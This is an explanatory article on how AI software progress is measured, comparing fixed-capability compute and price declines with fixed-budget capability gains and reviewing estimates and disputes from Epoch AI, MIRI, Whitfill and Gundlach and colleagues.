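# Fixed-capability cost decline and frontier capability gain as measures of AI software progress

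## Two ways to measure the same progress

AI systems improve partly because developers train them with more computing power and partly because they find better ways to use it. Software progress is the part that comes from better algorithms and data, such as new model architectures, improved training procedures, and cleaner or better-chosen training text. Many papers call it algorithmic progress.

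Researchers measure software progress indirectly, by comparing models from different dates while holding either performance or the training budget fixed. The *fixed-capability cost decline* is the factor by which the compute or money needed for a given level of performance falls each year. The *fixed-budget capability gain* is the capability added each year at an unchanged training budget.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. This is a decline in the cost of a fixed capability, though some of it came from cheaper hardware, not software. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives an example of a capability gain in *The least understood driver of AI progress*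 (2026). OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about the same amount of training compute, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

### Training compute and the scaling curve

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. If a developer trains a series of models with increasing compute, keeps the algorithms and data fixed, and plots each model's capability against its compute, the result is a scaling curve. The compute axis is usually logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. On this axis, the curve often looks close to a straight line.

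The vertical axis is harder to define. No single benchmark works for long, because weak models all score near zero on a hard one and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) therefore combine 38 benchmarks into one scale. They give each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, and assume that the model's score is an S-shaped function of the difference between the two, reaching 50% when they are equal. They fit these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models. On the resulting scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

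The zero and the unit of that scale are conventions. Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of one particular benchmark, but another choice would have worked as well. So a capability gain of "0.3 a year" means nothing without a reference point, such as the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A cost decline of "three times less compute" means the same thing on any scale. This is largely why researchers mostly report cost declines, even when they are really interested in how good the best models will become.

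### Why one measure gives the other

Ho and colleagues write the scaling curve as

C = k log F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute and log is the natural logarithm. The slope k says how much capability a given multiplication of compute adds. The intercept b stands for the quality of the software: with a higher b, the same compute yields a more capable model.

Now let new methods raise b by an amount Δb and leave k alone. At any fixed budget F, capability rises by exactly Δb, since nothing else in the equation has changed. To find the cost decline, fix the capability instead. Write F₀ for the compute that the old methods needed and F₁ for what the new ones need:

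k log F₀ + b = k log F₁ + b + Δb

Rearranging gives log(F₀/F₁) = Δb/k, so the compute needed falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). On the graph, moving the whole line up by Δb is the same as moving it left by Δb/k. Pilz and colleagues call the leftward shift an "access effect", because more actors can now afford a given level of performance, and the upward shift a "performance effect", because each actor gets more for its money. The geometry is the same on their graph, but their horizontal axis is dollars, so their shifts include hardware gains.

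Under this equation, the capability gain is the same at every budget, and the cost decline is the same at every level of capability. Anyone who knows k can also convert either measure into the other.

Here is an example with round numbers. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points of capability, and a year's new methods add 5 points at every budget. Five points is half of what a tenfold increase buys, so the new methods are worth half a step on the logarithmic axis, a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2. If a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP produced a score of 100 at the start of the year, the rest follows:

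| | Start of the year | End of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 10²³ FLOP | 80 | 85 |
| Score from 10²⁵ FLOP | 100 | 105 |
| Compute for a score of 80 | 10²³ FLOP | 3.2 × 10²² FLOP |
| Compute for a score of 100 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Compute for a score of 105 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |

(In the equation's natural logarithms, k is 10/ln 10, or about 4.34, and exp(5/4.34) gives the same 3.2.)

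This conversion depends heavily on the slope. If the yearly gain stays at 5 points but a tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points instead of 10, the cost decline drops to 10^0.25, or 1.8 times a year. If a tenfold increase adds only 5 points, the cost decline is 10 times a year. A fast cost decline can therefore mean that software is improving quickly, or that compute adds so little capability that even a modest software improvement matches the effect of a large increase in compute. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues looked at families of models that share a training recipe and differ in size, such as Meta's LLaMA series. A poor estimate of k makes the conversion inaccurate in either direction.

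Many authors prefer to quote a doubling time, the months in which software efficiency doubles, or equivalently the months in which the compute needed for a fixed capability halves. The conversion is

months = 12 ln 2 / ln(yearly factor)

The factor of 3.2 in the example gives a doubling time of 7.2 months. A yearly factor of 2 gives 12 months by definition, a factor of 3 gives 7.6, and a factor of 10 gives 3.6. Doubling times differ less when progress is fast. Going from 10 times a year to 60 times a year shortens the doubling time by only about a month and a half, even though it greatly increases what a given budget can do after three years.

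### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

The same reasoning works for a single invention. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define the compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C, without the new technique, and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model with the same compute C and the new technique.
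3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to match that better performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the old method needs five times the compute to match the new one, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and often could give only a lower bound. Toolformer, for instance, is a fairly small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests is above 20. The gain from tool use doesn't extend to tasks in general, because more compute tends to help with nearly all of them, while a calculator helps with arithmetic.

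The procedure starts from the improved model and finds the larger compute budget at which the old methods would match it. One can also start from the old model and find the smaller budget at which the new methods match it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) takes this second approach. If the old method uses compute C, the new method matches it with C/f(C), where f(C) is the gain and can vary with C. If the curves are parallel, f is constant and both approaches give the same result. In practice, though, they differ greatly in what a researcher can observe. Starting from an old model, a researcher can simply train a new model that matches it with less compute. Starting from the best model in the world, the researcher needs to know how the old methods would have performed at a compute budget that nobody has ever used with them.

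Effective compute applies the idea of compute-equivalent gain, which covers one invention, to all inventions together. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software since a reference date. In the worked example, a developer who uses 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of the year has an effective compute of 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP relative to the start of the year. The developer gets a score of 105, which the older methods would have needed 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of real compute to reach. Effective compute puts growth in chips and growth in software on the same scale, so forecasters can conveniently multiply them together when modeling future AI progress.

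### Where the measures came from

Much of this thinking goes back to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, an OpenAI paper by Hernandez and Brown (2020). Machine-learning researchers usually reported progress as a new record score, regardless of how much compute it took. Hernandez and Brown thought gains in such scores were hard to add up or compare. A rise from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy, they pointed out, is far more impressive than one from 89% to 94%, though each is about five points. So they held performance constant and measured how much compute was needed to reach it.

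"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" used a fixed target, the accuracy of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet scored 79.1% on ImageNet, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses. The paper measured how many operations it took to train later networks to match that score, using public re-implementations and mostly the suggested settings. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, a version of ShuffleNet 25 times less, and EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, 44 times less. The paper gives a doubling time of 16 months over seven years. (Forty-four is about five and a half doublings, which gives a little over 15 months by simple division.) Over the same period, Moore's law, the rule of thumb for progress in computer chips, would have given a factor of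 11.

The figure of 44 depends partly on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and spent the rest on the last 0.3 points. Hernandez and Brown note that if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30. They also tried a higher target, the accuracy of a 2015 network called ResNet-50, and got a doubling time of 17 months, close to their original 16. In a later study for Epoch AI, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued that this kind of estimate could vary by around a factor of ten between an easy target and a hard one. Their statistical model of about a hundred vision systems gave a doubling time of nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months, which includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate. The choice of target would not matter if C = k log F + b held with a constant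 k.

The 44-fold decline was measured by training both the old and new networks until they reached the target. Hernandez and Brown instead calculated the growth in effective compute from two other figures. Earlier OpenAI work had found that the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied this by 25, the efficiency gain up to 2018, to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. To explain the result, they imagined someone "scaling up" the models of 2012 until they matched the abilities of 2018, with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that".

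Hernandez and Brown first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge amount of compute, but they dropped the idea because nobody had ever done this, so there was no result to observe. Instead, they took the 25-fold efficiency gain they had measured at AlexNet's level of performance, a modest target by 2018, and applied it to the largest experiments of the day. This is valid if the gain is the same at every scale. They called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest and suspected that 25 was too low. The first system to reach a new ability may already use much less compute than older methods would have needed, and a measurement that starts only once the ability exists misses that saving. They suggested that the saving could be a factor of 100 or more.

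The usual substitute for the missing experiment is to train old methods at affordable budgets, fit a scaling curve and extrapolate. Later work adopted the same concept and faced the same difficulty. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, applies the concept to text instead of images. It treats better software as if it multiplied a model's parameters and training data by factors that grow exponentially with time. It also notes that Tom Davidson had built a similar idea into an economic model. The concept began as a thought experiment about image classifiers and is now used in forecasts about AI as a whole.

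All of these conversions assume that the curves are parallel, meaning that new methods help a small training run and a huge one by the same factor, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute. They also assume that developers train every model independently, so that a cheap model does not depend on the expensive one it matches. In practice, developers often train weaker models on the outputs of stronger ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds the largest effects of technical progress in models well below the frontier, which is a hint that the two measures diverge.

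## The falling compute needed to train to a fixed capability

Researchers have two main ways of estimating how fast the training compute for a fixed capability falls. One works directly from the release dates and training compute of individual models. Epoch AI nicknames it the "lines on a graph" approach, and it has four steps:

1. Choose a capability threshold, such as a score of 40 on an index of benchmark results.
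2. Find the first model that reached it.
3. Go forward in time and keep each later model that reached the threshold with less training compute than any model before it.
4. Plot these record-setting models by release date and compute, with compute on a logarithmic axis, and fit a straight line.

If the line falls by a factor of ten over a year, training to that capability takes a tenth of the compute it took a year earlier. Researchers usually repeat the measurement at several capability thresholds and average the slopes.

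The other way is to fit a statistical equation in which a model's performance depends on its training resources and its date. The fit uses every model in the data set, including the many that set no record. Any improvement over time that extra resources can't explain counts as software progress.

Hernandez and Brown used an early form of the threshold method, with AlexNet's accuracy as their main target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) explain in *Revisiting algorithmic progress* why the measured gain depends so heavily on the target. Old designs can reach an easy target with more compute, so better algorithms appear to add little. An old design might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, so almost all of the gain looks algorithmic. For example, if an old network levels off at 80% accuracy however long it trains, a newer one might need a third of the old one's compute to reach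 60% and a thousandth of it to reach 79%. The saving at 81% would be infinite, because the old network never reaches that accuracy.

Erdil and Besiroglu's full paper, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), therefore uses the statistical method. They attribute about 45% of the progress in image classification to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. They calculated these shares with Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. More than three quarters of the algorithmic progress came from using compute more efficiently, and the rest came from using data more efficiently.

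### A scaling law with a time term

*Algorithmic progress in language models* brought the statistical method to text. Its data run from 2012 to 2023, so its result is by now a historical one. The starting point is a scaling law that earlier researchers had fitted to language models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word of a test text. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that no model can avoid. A, B, α and β are constants, and the exponents α and β set how quickly the loss falls as N and D grow.

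Software enters as a multiplier. The researchers replace N with N·exp(α′t) and D with D·exp(β′t), where t is the number of years since a reference date. A newer model then behaves like an older one with more parameters and more text. After this substitution, the last term of the equation becomes

(B/D^β) · exp(−β_year · t), where β_year = β · β′

Fitting the equation gives β and β_year. Dividing β_year by β gives β′, the yearly growth rate of data efficiency, just as Δb was divided by k for the scaling curve. The growth rate of parameter efficiency is calculated the same way. Since training takes roughly 6ND operations, the two rates add up to the growth rate of compute efficiency.

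The researchers collected more than 400 language models tested on Penn Treebank or on one of two sets of Wikipedia articles, of which about 231 had all the data the equation needs. They tried around 90 versions of the equation and judged each by how well it predicted each language model's result when fitted to the others. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten most predictive versions gave a halving time of 7.8 months and a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

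These numbers cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leave out later fine-tuning and better ways of prompting a finished model. They also don't distinguish better data from better use of the same data. The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, accounts for a good part of the total. Its compute-equivalent gain was about 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7), or almost two years of average progress.

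If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, pre-training became about 22,000 times more efficient over that period. The data don't show a gain of even 10,000 times, but the researchers point out that this is unsurprising because nobody trained early designs with huge amounts of compute. They also warn that models grew during the same years that algorithms improved, which makes it hard to separate the two effects with a regression.

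### Labs with different software at the same date

The equation gives every lab the same software quality at any one date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, finds this hard to believe. It would mean that Anthropic couldn't have better algorithms than xAI in 2025, or xAI better ones than a university. He adds a term ε for each lab's lead or lag and works out what happens to an estimate that ignores it. To keep the algebra short, he looks only at data. In logarithms, the equation becomes

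ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year · t − βε

Nobody observes ε, and it is probably related to D, because labs decide how much to spend on a training run after they have seen, in smaller experiments, how good their algorithms are. If the two were unrelated, ε would only add noise.

If the labs with the best software also train on the most data, the regression attributes all of their lower loss to the data, even though part of it comes from the software. The estimate of β is then too high, so β_year/β is too low and progress looks slower than it is. If labs with weaker software compensate by training on more data, the estimate of β is too low and progress looks faster than it is.

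Whitfill can see a case for either a positive or a negative correlation between the size of a firm's data set and the quality of its algorithms. Firms with the largest data sets tend to have strong engineering in general, which would include their algorithms. But a firm whose algorithms let it release the leading model with a modest amount of data has little reason to gather more.

Whitfill has some evidence on the size of the error. Experiments that hold the algorithms fixed estimate β at about 0.37, while *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates it at about 0.04. Because β is the denominator, a value nine times too low makes progress look nine times too fast. If that applied to compute as a whole, the 8.4 months would become more than six years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two values could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the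 gap to the scale of the models in its sample.

He also ran a simulation with the real data-set sizes and dates but an invented true rate of progress, 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% when data and software quality had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The size of the errors depends on how much labs differ, which he had to assume. His summary of the work, *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, reports a largest error in the simulation of a factor of four.

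Anson Ho, one of the two lead authors of the 2024 paper, accepts the objection in his 2026 review for Epoch AI, and calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The review also gives a wider confidence interval for the old estimate. The central figure is still about 3 times a year, but the interval now runs from 1.5 to 64 times. The original one, converted from months, ran from about 1.8 to 6.3. The extra width comes from updated data, so Whitfill's objection adds uncertainty on top of it. (Whitfill also found a bug in the paper's code, which turned out to change little.)

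The objection weakens the figure of 3 but doesn't provide a replacement, because nobody knows the direction of the correlation. Whitfill suggests experiments in which researchers themselves assign the compute or the algorithms. Ho and Whitfill argue for better evidence of this kind in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

### Thresholds again, with recent models

Aaron Scher went back to thresholds to study the models of 2023 to 2025. His analysis is MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and kept only the estimates that Epoch labels "confident" or "likely". For capability, he used the Intelligence Index of the firm Artificial Analysis, which at that time averaged ten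 benchmarks. He then fitted a line through the record-setting models at each threshold:

| Index score to reach | Record-setting models | Dates of first and last | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023, August 2025 | 15.7× |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023, April 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023, July 2025 | 10.9× |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023, July 2025 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024, July 2025 | 210× |
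| 30 | 5 | December 2024, September 2025 | 16.6× |
| 35 | 5 | January 2025, September 2025 | 25.9× |
| 40 | 6 | January 2025, September 2025 | 16.5× |
| 45 | 6 | February 2025, September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August 2025, September 2025 | 2.1× |
| 55 | 2 | August 2025, September 2025 | 11.3× |
| 60 | 2 | August 2025, September 2025 | 5.7× |

The median slope is 16 times a year. MIRI's headline figure of 60 is a weighted mean of the slopes, which comes to 57 before rounding. Scher chose the weights by judgement and gave no weight to scores of 50 and above, where he had at most two record-setters to fit a line to.

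The gap between 16 and 60 is largely due to the threshold of 45. Without that threshold, the same weights give about 25. The first model to reach 45 was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Over the next seven months, the fitted line falls by a factor of a little over 300, equivalent to 30,000 over a full year. Part of that fall came about a week after Grok 3, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also passed 45 and, by Epoch's estimate, had used far less compute. Scher acknowledges that algorithms did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week.

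The longest lines in the table give lower figures. The lines at 5, 15 and 20 each cover more than two years, and they fall by 16, 11 and 9 times a year. Even these may start from too high a compute figure. GPT-4, which scores 21.5, is the first model in Scher's data to pass any of the lowest four thresholds. Some weaker and cheaper model had almost certainly passed 5 before it, but such models lack either a compute estimate or an index score. GPT-4 probably was the first to pass 20, though. The line at 20 falls by 8.6 times a year and is the best-supported row in the table, with eight record-setters over 28 months.

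The method also tends to select models whose training compute Epoch has underestimated, because it keeps the models with the lowest estimates. Models whose compute Epoch has overestimated usually drop out. Early versions of Scher's analysis put the decline in compute at about 200-fold a year, until he found and corrected some mistaken entries. Artificial Analysis had also only estimated the capability scores of some older models. Starting the analysis in July 2024, which avoids most of those models, leaves the median at about 17-fold a year.

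As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about one-eleventh as much, and beat the older model when it reasoned before answering. At the headline rate of 60-fold a year, an elevenfold reduction should take 7.1 months, close to the actual gap. The pair alone implies a rate of about 47-fold a year.

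Both models come from one company, so the comparison avoids differences between labs. The newer model, though, wrote about seven times as much text to complete the index, and some of its lead comes from that extra computation at answer time. Scher also compared the two base models, before any training in reasoning, and found them about equal, so the elevenfold saving doesn't depend on the reasoning. The check is limited to a single pair, which Scher picked partly because both models were near the frontier of compute efficiency.

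Scher's overall estimate is lower than the figure in his title. He estimates that the compute needed to train to a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

### The same method on another scale

Ho and colleagues had already tried nearly the same procedure, as a check on their main estimate of about 6 times a year. They used their own capability scale, on which GPT-5 stands about one unit above GPT-4, and sorted models into bands 0.3 units wide. Within each band they started from the first model and followed the later ones that used less compute than any before:

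| Capability band | Models in the band | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.1 | 12 | 5× |
| 0.9 to 1.2 | 11 | 3× |
| 1.2 to 1.5 | 9 | 400× |
| 1.3 to 1.6 | 7 | 300× |
| 1.4 to 1.7 | 12 | 10× |
| 1.7 to 2.0 | 10 | 40× |
| 1.8 to 2.1 | 8 | 20× |
| 1.9 to 2.2 | 9 | 10× |
| 2.0 to 2.3 | 8 | 2× |
| 2.1 to 2.4 | 6 | 2× |

The median result is a tenfold fall in required compute per year, but the results range from 2-fold to 400-fold, and Ho and colleagues call the method "quite unreliable". Many of the bands overlap, so the table's ten rows provide less evidence than ten independent estimates would. The two highest values come from bands that share two thirds of their range, as do the two lowest.

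The bands are also wide, at 0.3 units. By Ho and colleagues' estimate of how capability rises with compute, that is about a factor of six in training compute. A new model at the bottom of a band can therefore use about a sixth of the training compute of an earlier model at the top, even if the software is the same. Scher's thresholds limit this problem because every later model has to reach the same score, though the first model may still overshoot it.

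Scher thinks Ho and colleagues were wrong to put these results in an appendix. Their main estimate takes its slope from only twelve models, all from Meta's Llama series, and the direct method uses many more. He is right about the numbers, but more models don't help if the first one in each series is unusually inefficient.

Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two models performed about equally well, but GPT-5 took about a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. Software didn't improve at anything like that rate. More likely, OpenAI was already more efficient than xAI, and the calculation counts the gap between the two labs as progress over time.

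An inefficient first model inflates the estimated rate of progress more when the series is short. Suppose software improves tenfold a year, but the first model to reach a threshold comes from a lab that is five times less efficient than the best. If an efficient lab matches that model two years later, it will need 500 times less compute, an apparent improvement of about 22 times a year. If it does so after six months, it will need about 16 times less, an apparent improvement of about 250 times a year. This is Whitfill's objection applied to thresholds, and it helps explain why short series such as Scher's at 45 can give absurd results.

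### The dispute over Grok 3 and Llama 3.1

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected in the comments on Scher's post that two models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, drove the result. He wrote that the developers of both were widely thought to have used a huge amount of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. He would have preferred two separate estimates, one for catching up with models like these and one for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

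Scher had already tested how much individual models mattered by removing one at a time and redrawing the lines. Llama 3.1 405B set a record only at the threshold of 25, and it wasn't the most influential model there. Grok 3 mattered more, but without it the line at 45 still fell more than 3,000-fold a year. The lines at 30, 35 and 40, where neither model set a record, fell 17- to 26-fold a year. He then reran the analysis without either model. The weighted mean rate of decline dropped from 57-fold to 44-fold a year, and the median stayed at 16-fold.

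Shah conceded that his claim was wrong. He still thought it significant that removing two models moved the mean so far, and suspected that Grok 3 accounted for nearly all of the change. He preferred the median for that reason. He also objected that the results varied so widely and depended so much on choices that shouldn't matter. For example, when Scher included less certain compute estimates, Grok 4 entered the data, and the compute needed to reach one threshold appeared to fall by a factor of more than 10¹⁶ per year.

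Scher conceded that the data leave out many proprietary models because nobody outside the companies knows their training compute. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level before Grok 3 did, and plausibly with less compute. With o1 in the data, the line at 45 would have started lower and fallen less steeply. Shah expected missing models to bias the estimate downwards more often than upwards, so it's unclear what a complete data set would show.

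By the end, Shah and Scher disagreed more about what the number meant than about the number itself. Shah thought 3 times a year was too low for catching up to an existing capability. He thought 16 to 26 times was reasonable, or perhaps slightly high, for the fall in compute needed to reach a given benchmark score. But he thought such figures overstated software progress, because developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks and test questions leak into the training data. Newer models are also more likely to have been trained to reason, which moves some of the compute from training to answering. Scher accepted the points about benchmarks as limitations. He saw reasoning as an algorithmic advance, though he agreed that it makes training compute a less complete measure of the total compute used.

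Scher's rerun counters the objection that two bad models produced his result. The figure of 60 is still unreliable, because a single threshold accounts for more than half of it. The median is much more robust and is closer to Ho and colleagues' median of 10.

### A forecast for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index, and Epoch estimates that it took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher predicted that a year later the model needing the least training compute to reach 65 would take about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. Shah declined to bet because settling a bet takes time, but he forecast about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. Scher's central estimate implies a 20-fold fall in training compute, and Shah's implies a fall of about 13-fold. The top of Shah's interval still implies an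 almost fourfold fall.

The date has passed, but a published index score may not be enough to settle the question. Scher expected Artificial Analysis to change the benchmarks in its index over time, and a score of 65 on a harder set would require a more capable model than it did in 2025. A fair test would run DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and the low-compute models of 2026 on the same version of the index, and would need a training-compute estimate for each.

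Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI gives a newer estimate. His best guess is that the compute needed falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, though he suggests that this guess could easily change. He relies on quite different methods all pointing to a several-fold fall each year, even though he trusts none of them on its own. Unlike the older figure of 3-fold, his guess is meant to cover all training compute, including the later stages in which developers teach models to reason. The guess is weakest for those stages because companies publish too little about the compute they use there for anyone to measure a trend.

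## The falling cost of running a model of fixed ability

A developer trains a model once, but running it takes additional computing power each time. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens (short pieces of text) takes about 6ND operations, while generating one token takes about 2N. A developer who halves N and quadruples D therefore doubles the training compute and halves the compute per generated token. If the new model is only as capable as the old one, training efficiency has fallen while running efficiency has risen.

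Running efficiency is the amount of work of a given quality that a trained model does per unit of compute. It determines how many copies of a model a fixed stock of chips can run. Suppose the chips perform 10¹⁸ useful operations a second, and a model with 100 billion parameters writes 50 tokens a second. Each copy uses 10¹³ operations a second, so the chips can run 100,000 copies. If a new model does the same work with a third of the compute, the chips can run 300,000 copies. Reducing only the training compute would leave the number at 100,000.

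### From a listed price to running efficiency

Companies rarely publish how much compute they use to run their models, but they do publish prices, usually per million tokens. Stanford's AI Index for 2025, as quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, put the price of GPT-3.5's level of performance at $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. That is a fall of about 19 times a year, but not all of it came from software. The cost of a task has four parts:

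cost per task = tokens per task × operations per token × hardware cost per operation × markup

The markup is the ratio of the seller's price to its hardware cost. A listed price combines everything except the number of tokens, while running efficiency depends only on tokens per task and operations per token. Getting from one to the other takes four steps:

1. Multiply the price per token by the tokens a model uses on a task.
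2. Compare the cheapest models that did the task equally well at different dates.
3. Divide the fall in cost by the fall in hardware cost.
4. Divide again by any fall in the markup.

Suppose the price per token falls 20-fold in a year, but the newer model uses twice as many tokens per task. The cost per task then falls 10-fold. If hardware prices fall by a factor of 1.5 and markups by a factor of 1.3 over the same year, the compute per task falls about fivefold.

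Several kinds of software improvement can produce that remainder. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) separates methods that reduce the number of operations needed to run a model of a given size, such as storing intermediate results, from methods that make a small model perform like a larger one. Developers can also make a small model more capable by training it for longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more compute for training can cut the compute needed to run a model about tenfold. That saving requires no new algorithm, but it still looks like software progress in the price data.

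### Prices at fixed benchmark scores

The most careful attempt at these steps comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*. They collected archived Artificial Analysis price listings from April 2024 to November 2025 and took the lowest price any provider charged for each model. To get the cost of running a whole benchmark, they multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used when Epoch AI tested it. They did this for GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). They had 138 prices covering 93 models for GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices covering 19 models for SWE-bench Verified.

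For each benchmark they fitted the equation

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t + error

Here t is time in years, and logit(score) is ln(score/(1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. At a fixed score, cost falls by a factor of exp(−β₂) a year. The main sample leaves out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one.

To reduce the effect of falling markups, they repeated the analysis with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition between hosts should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. To account for cheaper hardware, they assumed that a given level of hardware performance costs 30% less each year, which means dividing by 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

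| Yearly fall in cost (90% interval) | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× (2.4 to 11.5) | 11.7× (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7× (0.7 to 32.2) |
| Open models | 4.6× (2.2 to 9.6) | 4.7× (1.9 to 11.3) | too few models |
| Open models, hardware gains removed | 3.2× (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.3× (1.4 to 7.9) | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize the results as a fall in price by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, with software contributing a factor of about 3. An annual factor of 3.2 means that running efficiency doubles about every seven months.

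Updating the hardware correction makes little difference. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023. A 30% fall in cost equals a 43% rise in performance per dollar, so the newer figure would only lower the estimate from 3.2 to 3.1. But Epoch AI finds almost no gain until mid-2024 and then a rough doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so hardware may have improved somewhat faster than average during the period Gundlach and colleagues studied.

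I'm less convinced by the correction for markups.

Restricting the sample to open models lowers the GPQA Diamond figure from 5.3 to 4.6 and the AIME figure from 11.7 to 4.7. A model's price per token is the same on every benchmark, so a general fall in markups should affect both figures about equally. The difference may instead be noise, since the intervals are wide. Another possibility is that closed models became more efficient at mathematics faster than open ones did, in which case a software factor of 3 is too low.

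The choice of sample matters even more. With every open model included, the hardware-adjusted factor is 1.9 on AIME and 0.85 on GPQA Diamond, and the GPQA Diamond figure would mean a slight rise in cost. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers are optimizing for something other than cost, such as speed. But their filter also makes the measured fall steeper, because it keeps an expensive early model that no earlier model beat and drops an equally expensive later one.

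The rate of decline also depends on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold.

The software factor of 3 matches the older estimate for training compute in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the match as agreement between two measurements. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rejects that reading and attributes most of the gain in running efficiency to distillation. The match is weak evidence because both estimates have wide intervals, and training efficiency and running efficiency can move in opposite directions.

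### Why prices per token fall faster

Estimates that ignore the number of tokens used are usually much higher. Epoch AI found that the price per token of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score, and 40-fold a year for GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions. In an appendix to his study of training compute, Scher found yearly falls of 3.4-fold to about 970-fold, with a median of 37 and a weighted mean of 82. He noted that the cost of running the whole index would be a better measure, and deferred to Gundlach and colleagues for that.

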